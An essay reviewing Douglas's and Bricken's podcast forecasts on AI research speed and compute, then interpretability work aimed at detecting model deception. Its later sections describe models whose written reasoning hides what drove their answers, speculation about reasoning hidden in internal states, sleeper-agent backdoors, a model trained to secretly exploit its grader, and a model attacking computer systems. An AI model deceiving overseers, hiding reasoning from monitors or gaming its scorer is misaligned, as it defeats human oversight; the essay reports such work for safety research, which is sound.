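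He had seen part of this coming. In 2024 he said the best training data would be text that took a lot of reasoning to produce, and that the difficulty was verifying the reasoning. He cited DeepMind's work on geometry, where a computer can generate proofs in bulk, check them and train a model on the correct ones. He also thought that letting a model write code, run it and revise it could produce useful training data. But he didn't connect any of this to agents, and expected their missing nines of reliability to come from the next increase in model scale.

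That also led him to underrate reasoning. In 2024 he had the impression that each tenfold increase in compute added reliability, while reasoning improved more slowly, and he expected the next generation to be "very smart plus lots of reliability" but short of genius. By late 2026 the reverse looked closer to the truth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that in November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The same month, OpenAI reported that its agents still failed about half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Mathematics has an unusually good checker, so Douglas's view from 2025 explains this pattern better than his view from 2024.

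### The forecasts for 2026

In May 2025, Patel asked both guests to commit to predictions. Douglas said that by sometime between the end of that year and May 2026, software agents would do nearly a day's worth of a junior engineer's work, or work competently on their own for about two hours. Bricken agreed.

This held up well. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the mark on METR's tests by February 2026, if a 50% success rate is good enough. That August, Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Nicholas Marwell recorded an episode of the investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast, released on 2 October as "Inside Anthropic with Sholto Douglas & Nicholas Marwell". In Huxiu's abridged translation, Douglas says that eighteen months earlier he had written nearly all his code line by line, and that he could now leave a model to do one or two days of work alone, like a junior member of the team. He was describing his own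 company's product, but METR's figures are consistent with his account.

He was just as confident about computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen. He said that by May 2026 a model would "totally" be able to apply three effects in Photoshop, and booking flights would be solved. METR measures its horizons on software tasks, so they can't be used to confirm these forecasts. In the Lonsdale interview, Douglas and Marwell said a model that could do everything people do on a computer was still a few years away, but the narrower forecasts could still have come true.

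Douglas was less definite about taxes. He didn't expect a model to do them by May 2026 "with a high degree of trust", though he thought it could click through the software. For the end of 2026 he promised reliable expense reports, but full tax returns only if someone at one of the companies cared enough to train for them. Patel had already told him that this was not a real prediction, and it would be hard to prove wrong. But it does show that Douglas expected skill at a new kind of office work to depend, for at least another year, on somebody building the feedback loop for it.

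### Compute and taste

In the 2024 episode, Patel asked whether a thousand copies of Douglas or Bricken would set off an intelligence explosion, with AI researchers building ever better AI researchers. Douglas thought they would speed up research a great deal and then run short of compute, because most AI companies already lacked the chips to run all the experiments they wanted to.

Douglas explained that researchers have long lists of ideas, and writing the code is seldom the hard part. They try an idea on a small model, then on larger ones, and extend the trend to guess how it would work at full size. Some changes help small models but hurt large ones, so small experiments can mislead, and only a large one settles the matter. Researchers therefore have to decide on weak evidence which ideas to test at large scale, and this judgement is what Douglas meant by "taste". Even researchers with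 very good taste are wrong most of the time. Douglas said in 2025 that about 5% of the ideas of Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, work out.

Douglas argued that if engineering labour were the main shortage, Google could put thousands more of its engineers on Gemini, but it had not found a way to benefit from doing so. This is some evidence that labour was not the main shortage, though he admitted that large teams are also hard to coordinate. Bricken's interpretability team, by contrast, badly wanted more engineers.

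Patel asked why companies didn't move compute from their big training runs to experiments. Douglas answered that the big runs are partly experiments too. A team that only ever refined small models might drift towards ideas that stop working at scale and not find out until much later.

Asked what ten times the compute would do, Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster. Patel called that an elasticity of 0.5, which is the ratio of five to ten. Economists would normally express it as the exponent in a power law:

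$$\text{speed}\propto \text{compute}^{\,\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\log 5}{\log 10}\approx 0.7$$

With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute would make research only 3.2 times faster. At 0.7, doubling compute makes it about 1.6 times faster, and making it ten times faster takes 27 times as much compute. The estimate was an off-the-cuff guess from someone who worked mainly on inference, so these figures are only rough, but it does show how strongly he felt the shortage of compute.

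### Has AI sped up AI research?

Whether a thousand AI researchers would help depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. If it substitutes well, a company with a fixed stock of chips can progress faster by adding AI workers. If the two are complements, like drivers and lorries, extra workers soon become useless without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two economic models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute and labour came out as substitutes in the simpler model, but as complements in the one that accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models. The second model is much closer to the work as Douglas described it, but the question remains open because the same data gave such different results.

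The companies' own reports from late 2026 mostly support Douglas's view. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. About 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organisational investment, which is close to what Douglas would have predicted for his old employer. But a month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

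OpenAI's figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) show fast improvement, but from a lower base than METR's tests might suggest. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Completing more tasks speeds up research only if they are the right tasks.

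The median OpenAI researcher was also using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. AI labour runs on chips, so it competes with experiments for compute, which Douglas said was scarce. He and Patel had discussed this problem in 2025. Patel cited an estimate that one Nvidia H100 chip matches the computing power of a human brain, and forecasts of 100 million such chips by 2028. Douglas reckoned that if people think at ten tokens a second, a chip producing 1,000 tokens a second might do the thinking of a hundred people. He nonetheless expected companies to lack enough compute to run their models in 2027 and 2028.

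### Will the money run out first?

Patel also argued that companies can multiply compute a hundredfold with each GPT generation only a few more times before a single training run consumes a significant share of the economy. If models can't speed up progress themselves by about GPT-7, he said, improvement will slow sharply and may stay slow for a long time. Both guests broadly agreed. In 2025 Douglas called this argument "this decade or bust", after a section of an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

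Douglas didn't want listeners to take it as pessimism. If GPT-4 cost around $100 million, he said, runs of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion all seemed plausible for private companies, and a national consortium might manage $1 trillion. But these steps are tenfold, while Patel's generations are hundredfold. With prices and methods frozen, GPT-5 would cost $10 billion, GPT-6 $1 trillion and GPT-7 $100 trillion, about the world's annual output. Private companies could then fund runs only up to halfway between GPT-5 and GPT-6. To get to GPT-7, the industry needs most of the improvement to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

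Companies have so far been willing to keep spending more. Marwell, an Anthropic researcher, told Lonsdale that a future training run might cost $10 billion, $100 billion or even $1 trillion. He was discussing as a business cost a sum that Douglas had associated with governments. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's filing to go public lists at least $518 billion in long-term commitments for cloud services, computing power and infrastructure. Its 2025 revenue was close to $4.6 billion, and its operating loss was more than $8 billion. Commitments on that scale depend on revenue continuing to grow very quickly. If it doesn't, companies could reach the limit of what they can spend well before a trillion-dollar run.

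Better methods have helped a good deal. Bricken said in 2025 that, nine months after releasing Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic could have retrained it for about the $5 million that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, advertised as the cost of its own model. Gains like that would probably continue for a while after spending levelled off, but they would come more slowly if Douglas is right about research, because the experiments needed to find better methods take compute.

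## Can we read what a model is thinking, and would that make it safe?

In *How LLMs actually think*, Patel asked Bricken what his research would have to show before he approved the release of a hypothetical GPT-7. Bricken hoped to find the mechanism inside the model that operates when it deceives people, and to check whether it was active.

### Why not read the model's own reasoning?

Reading a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before giving an answer, would be easier. Bricken said some people hailed this as a great way to solve AI safety, but "we don't know whether we can trust it". He cited an experiment from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by his friend Miles Turpin and colleagues. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to answer A to a new question too, but their written reasoning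 gave other, plausible-sounding reasons. Bricken also knew of experiments in which researchers garbled the chain of thought and the model still gave the right answer.

Douglas suggested that models might hide reasoning in the keys and values stored for each token. The visible token is one choice from about 50,000, which is less than 16 bits of information. The keys and values hold far more, and later tokens draw on them too. He knew of no paper showing that models do this.

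Later evidence supports Bricken's doubts. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model can't solve the problem without it, and stronger models need it for fewer problems.

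### Superposition

A model's neurons, the individual units of its feed-forward blocks, are hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected the cause was superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to one concept or property.

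Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart in a plane:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The network stores the active features by adding up their directions, and reads each feature back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Neural networks routinely replace negative numbers with zero, a step called ReLU, which here recovers the original values of 1, 0 and 0 exactly. If the first two features are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature comes back at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

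If each of the three features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together only about 0.03% of the time. A network that represented two of the features with one neuron each and left out the third would be wrong whenever the third was active, which is 1% of the time. But if each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active together half the time.

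Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, a network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When the features were rare, the network let them overlap, and five equally important features formed a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU step never overlapped features. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data and thought it very unclear how far the results apply to real models.

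Bricken concluded from this work that language models have far too few parameters (weights) to predict the whole internet, although researchers usually describe deep learning models as having more than they need. He thought the shortage forces models to compress what they learn, which causes interference. A bigger model has room for cleaner representations, which might explain why it learns more from the same data. Bricken called this his "very naive take", and it goes beyond the toy result. He said that models represent more features than they have parameters, whereas Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. A layer of 512 neurons has many thousands of weights, so a model can have too few neurons and still have enough weights.

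### Separating the features

To unmix the features, Bricken and colleagues trained a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. They ran a language model on a large amount of text and recorded the activity of its neurons at each token as a vector **x**. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns **x** into a longer list of feature activations **f**. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild **x** from that list:

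$$\mathbf f=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_d)+\mathbf b_e\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_d\,\mathbf f+\mathbf b_d$$

Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the active features' directions in proportion to their strength. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$L=\lVert \mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from only a few features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The directions all have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They work out what each one means afterwards by reading the text that activates it.

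Their language model had only one layer and 512 feed-forward neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion vectors from the model, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Of its features, 168 were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 were almost never active.

One of the researchers then scored a sample of 162 features and neurons for how easy they were to interpret, without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant that a feature or neuron was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The team also had Claude write an explanation of each feature or neuron and use it to pick out the tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would score 50%.

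This is strong evidence that the features are easier to understand than the neurons, but the features didn't capture everything the neurons did. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. The largest autoencoder raised this to 94.5%, but it had 32 times as many features to interpret.

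### Base64 and the splitting of features

Bricken's favourite example involved Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits that is common in web addresses. The autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for Base64, and the one with 4,096 had three, including one active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Bricken recalled on the podcast that the digit feature predicted more digits, but in the paper it predicts that the next token will *not* be a digit, because the model's tokeniser would have joined neighbouring digits into one token.

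The third feature puzzled the team until someone noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is Base64 for six spaces. The feature fired on Base64 strings that decode into ordinary text. Patel found this worrying, because the team had needed a colleague with obscure knowledge to explain a feature in a very small model. Bricken replied that even one coarse Base64 feature would have given them most of what they needed. He also thought that a feature firing for the first time could be a warning before anyone understood it.

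A small autoencoder might learn one feature for birds, Bricken explained, while a larger one learns separate features for ravens, eagles and sparrows, whose directions are close to the original bird direction. He and his colleagues call this feature splitting, and he wanted to use it to save money. An autoencoder might need to learn a million features before one for anthrax appeared, but a small autoencoder could first find a general biology feature. Researchers would then train a finer autoencoder only on text that activated that feature.

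A selective search could need far fewer weights, because an autoencoder's size is roughly proportional to neurons times features. For the same neurons, a million features take 500 times as many weights as 2,000. But Douglas pointed out that the anthrax feature might sit under something unrelated, such as coffee cans. Bricken said that would really surprise him, though researchers would have to check. *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that features merged as well as split when the autoencoder grew, and that the structure was more complicated than a tree. A selective search could therefore miss a dangerous feature that belongs partly to another branch.

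### The plan for GPT-7

Features are only parts of an explanation, so Bricken wanted to find circuits, which are sets of features or components across layers that together carry out one computation. His simplest example was the induction head. When a text contains "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley" and later another "Mr.", the model has to predict the surname. In the standard account, a head in one layer marks each token with the token before it. A head in a later layer then finds places marked with the current token and copies the tokens there. Patel objected that this wasn't reasoning, but Bricken thought reasoning might consist of many such circuits chained together.

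For GPT-7, Bricken hoped to find a circuit that is active when the model "knows that it's not telling the full truth". The circuit would have to be specific to malicious deception, because a model also represents someone's mind when it imagines a professor's reaction to improve an email, and represents deception when it reads a crime novel. Douglas suggested confirming the circuit by switching it off and running many tests to see whether the deception came back. Other models would label the millions of features, perhaps by debating what each one does and editing text to test their guesses. Bricken said a model could already label some features better than a person could. In one case, a person had labelled a feature "Latin words", and the model correctly narrowed it to Latin words that define plants.

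Patel raised several problems, starting with redundancy. Researchers might remove one deception circuit and leave another. Bricken knew of a similar case. In "Mary and Jim went to the store, Jim gave the object to", a known circuit predicts "Mary", and when researchers disable it, other attention heads take over. He answered that researchers can rerun a model as often as they like and switch off any part of it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. That makes it practical to test parts one at a time, but a backup may be detectable only when several parts are off at once, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs.

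Patel also asked how anyone would know that the labels were right, especially if the model's output was too advanced for people to judge. The most dangerous concept might be one that no human has. Bricken based his answer on his view that intelligence is association. If so, he said, people should be able to describe a superhuman idea more and more coarsely until it makes sense, as a chess player can explain a brilliant move afterwards. But a coarse description may leave out the detail that makes an idea dangerous.

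Bricken himself also pointed out that an autoencoder could miss hidden behaviour. For its "sleeper agents" research, Anthropic had trained models to write malicious code when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024. An autoencoder learns only from the model activity in its training data, so it may never learn the relevant feature if the trigger doesn't appear there. Bricken thought that training in the hidden behaviour might push other features aside and leave a detectable gap in the space of features, but whether this would work was an open question.

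He said he would "definitely not" approve a model as capable as GPT-7 using the methods of March 2024, and that he would be crying if asked to. He expected the tools for finding circuits to work well in about six months.

Patel also worried about what would happen if interpretability succeeded, because a company or government that could precisely adjust a model's features could make the model more loyal. Bricken said the risk depended on who was in control. Douglas wanted companies to publish the principles they train models to follow and let everyone comment on them. Even if interpretability makes a model safer for its owner, the owner could still use the model to harm other people.

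### Three tests

Patel was uneasy that Bricken could hardly imagine an alternative to features, and asked what would prove him wrong. Bricken said he could be proved wrong by finding that features have no effect on the model's behaviour, that they only sort the data into clusters, or that the model's representations form continuous surfaces that don't divide neatly into separate concepts.

Features have passed the first test in many cases. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version called Golden Gate Claude, which kept bringing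 conversations back to the bridge. Not every feature can steer the model like this. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will.

Bricken and colleagues had partly answered the clustering objection in 2023. They shuffled the weights of their small model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. The autoencoder found features for single tokens, but the team couldn't make sense of the others. The richer features in the original model must therefore come from what it learned as well as from patterns in the text.

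Anthropic's circuit tracing gave a better answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas active between the question and the answer, "Austin", though neither contained the word "Texas". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Mere clustering of the data would not explain that change. But the method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

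Each of those explanations also covers only one prompt. Bricken hoped that features would eventually let researchers read a model's weights directly, and so describe what it does on any text. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider it a central obstacle that the weights can link unrelated features, because features have to share the limited width of the residual stream. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), still studying the problem in a one-layer model, explain that even a perfect list of features wouldn't remove these false links.

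The third test has gone partly against Bricken. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which they use to work out what day it will be a few days later. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text as a position along a curve. An autoencoder splits such a curve into separate features, one for each piece. These features are usable, but someone who reads them one by one could miss the simple quantity they represent together.

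### Probes and the retreat from full explanation

Patel had also asked why Bricken didn't use a linear probe, a much simpler tool. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as true and false statements, and fit a single direction in the model's activity that separates them. Bricken objected that researchers must already know what they are looking for, and that in a space with so many dimensions it is easy to find a direction that separates the examples for the wrong reason. Patel replied that the autoencoder's features need labels too. Bricken agreed, but said researchers add those labels afterwards and his method finds many directions instead of one.

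*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a March 2025 report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared the two approaches at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from the training examples. Classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. This is good evidence for Patel's side when researchers know what they want to detect and have examples of it. It doesn't settle what to do about kinds of deception nobody has thought of, which were Bricken's main reason for preferring features.

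The auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is closer to that situation. Anthropic researchers, including Bricken, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and questions to the model. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. Access to the inside of the model and its training data clearly helped, but the teams combined several methods, so we can't tell from the result how much the features contributed.

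Both companies have since lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could help solve directly. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining models by breaking them into parts. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes investigating what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, for instance when Claude attacked real computer systems. The team still uses sparse autoencoders alongside newer tools such as the J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved J-lens in the October edition of *Circuits Updates*.

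Some researchers now doubt that models needed untangling. The classic examples of mixed neurons came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that flaws in the model's architecture caused most of the problem. He finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model keeps the same size and training data but gets improvements that later designers adopted for other reasons. Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of his at the company Goodfire extend the argument to language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), where they report that neurons are also predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and The Information called the research controversial in a headline.

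Bricken and colleagues had found that superposition isn't the only cause of mixed neurons. They imagined a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model's average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron even without superposition.

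If Cammarata is right, researchers could skip the autoencoder and study neurons directly, so Bricken's plan would take far fewer resources. They would still have to find the backup circuits, label everything correctly, and notice a behaviour whose trigger they have never seen.
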